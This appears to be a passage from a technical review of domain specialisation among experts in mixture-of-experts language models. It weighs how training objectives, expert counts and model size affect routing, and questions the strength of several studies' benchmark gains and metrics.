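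The experiment used models of three sizes, trained on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematics with two sets of labels. One set has three classes, one for each source. The other has 49: 24 topics in English, the same 24 in Chinese, and mathematics. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Parameters | Experts (active) | Standard | 3 classes | 49 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
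| 3 billion | 64 (4) | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 60 (4) | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15 billion | 96 (8) | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

Unlike EMO, this method shows no drop in average quality with 49 classes, and it slowed training of the largest model by only about 2%. Li, Chen and colleagues also report lower language-modelling loss, but the benchmark gains are less certain than they look. Half of the 15-billion-parameter model's gain comes from one benchmark of science questions, ARC-Challenge, where its score rose by 3.7 points. All the scores on that benchmark are consistent with a test of 295 questions, so the rise amounts to 11 more correct answers. The evidence that larger models benefit more is also weak, because the gains with 49 classes were 0.78, 0.67 and 1.06 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the models have different expert counts.

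To test for specialisation, the researchers shuffled the rows of the router in one layer of the 15-billion-parameter model, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. This usually raised perplexity more in the models with the extra loss term, and by far the most in layer 4 of the model with 49 classes. The experts in those layers were evidently harder to exchange. Like Dai and colleagues' masking tests, this test does not show what the experts specialised in. Maps of expert use are more direct evidence, and in layer 4 they show less overlap between the experts used for English, Chinese and mathematics than in the standard model.

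These three categories are very broad, and two of them are languages with mostly different tokens. The main experiments also didn't include running the model with only some of its experts, so they can't show whether the new term produces groups of experts that work alone, as EMO's do.

Wang, Lu and colleagues tried a related idea after pretraining, fine-tuning Qwen3-30B on medical and legal text while rewarding the router for choosing experts that already seemed specialised in those subjects. Accuracy rose from 66% to 94.48%. Without a figure for ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from favouring those experts and how much from the extra training.

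### Do objectives matter more than expert count?

The training objective can greatly change domain specialisation even when the expert count stays the same. EMO lowered the similarity between most pairs of domains from above 0.6 to below 0.4. Wider balancing in *Demons in the Detail* and the extra loss terms in the reward models of Wang, Mu and colleagues also had large effects.

No experiment provides a matching figure for expert count. Obtaining one would require training language models that differ only in the number of experts and measuring how strongly the experts prefer particular domains. The granularity tests in the multilingual testbed come closest, but they measure which trade-off gives the lowest loss. The comparison of Qwen3 with R1 shows that other differences between models can outweigh a doubling of expert count, but it does not isolate the effect of the doubling itself.

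The evidence therefore supports the claim that adding experts is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large increase in domain specialisation, but not the broader claim that expert count has little effect.

The effects of the training objective and the ratio of total to active experts may also depend on each other. Mixtral's experts can form only four separate pairs, so no objective could give each of 24 domains its own pair. A layer with 127 routed experts can form 15 separate groups of eight, and far more groups that overlap slightly. A higher ratio gives an objective more groups to specialise, but ordinary training may leave many of them unused. EMO's standard counterpart had the same 128 experts and could not make good use of small groups of them.

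One of EMO's shorter experiments fits this account. On tests with a definite subject, a subset of 32 experts from the 128-expert model matched or beat a standard model trained with only 32 experts. The larger pool had allowed training to prepare different groups of experts for different subjects. But the two models differ in training objective as well as expert count. Training a 32-expert model with document pools would help to separate the effects of these two changes.

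### Larger models with the same number of experts

Model size is another confound, because the models with the most experts also tend to be the largest. Kang and colleagues kept the expert count at 64 per layer across the seven FLAME-MoE models, which have 38 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, but their results show little about how specialisation changes with size. They compared router saturation across sizes and found it was slower in the larger models. The rising token preferences and co-activation both come from the largest model, so they show change during training, not with size.

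The slower settling could mean that larger models take longer to reach a good division of labour among their experts, or that they keep refining it. It could also happen because their hidden states keep changing for longer. None of these possibilities implies that the experts in a larger model end up more or less specialised.

The *DBES* results allow a more direct comparison, although only between two models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Qwen3-235B-Thinking both activate 8 of 128 experts per layer, and the larger model has about eight times as many parameters. Their average scores are nearly identical, at 0.79 and 0.76 for routing specialisation and 0.50 and 0.51 for domain isolation. Wang, Lu and colleagues take the larger model's high scores as confirmation that scaling makes routing more selective. But the smaller model scores as high or higher in most domains, including medicine and law, and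 the larger one scores clearly higher only in mathematics.

They also argue that the larger model's experts are highly redundant, because its normalised effective rank is about 0.28, compared with 0.46 for the smaller model. This measure is the number of independent patterns of expert use across the layers, divided by the number of layers. The 235-billion-parameter model has about 26 patterns across 94 layers and the smaller model has about 22 across 48, so the larger model's lower score comes from its extra layers. The measure is also doubtful because it matches experts across layers by their numbers, which are arbitrary. Renumbering the experts in one layer would change the score without changing what the model does.

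Falke and colleagues changed model depth instead. Their standard model has one layer and 270 million parameters, and they also trained models with eight layers and 1.27 billion parameters. In the deeper models, only every other layer has experts, and the parameter counts are consistent with the same 32 experts with 4 active. The first expert layer in these models had low purity under every kind of balancing, while the last expert layer had higher purity than any single-layer model. Depth can therefore have opposite effects in different parts of a model, and an average over layers could hide both. Comparing layers at the same position in models of different depths may also be misleading.

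The three models from Li, Chen and colleagues do not add to this evidence, because their expert counts differ and the specialisation tests cover only the largest model. Other studies that trained models of several sizes, including those by Krajewski and colleagues and by Liew and colleagues, measured loss rather than specialisation.

The evidence on model size consists of only one pair of finished models whose specialisation barely differs, one comparison of depth on text in eight languages, and a series that shows when routing settles. It gives no reason to think that size alone explains the differences between models with few and many experts, but it is far too limited to rule that out.

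A proper test need not take much compute. Falke and colleagues trained 98 single-layer models in the multilingual testbed to study balancing, each on about 10.5 billion tokens. A similar number could cover several expert counts, active fractions and model widths, with the data and balancing held constant. It would be harder to replace the eight languages with subjects in a single language, where a router can't succeed by recognising the script.
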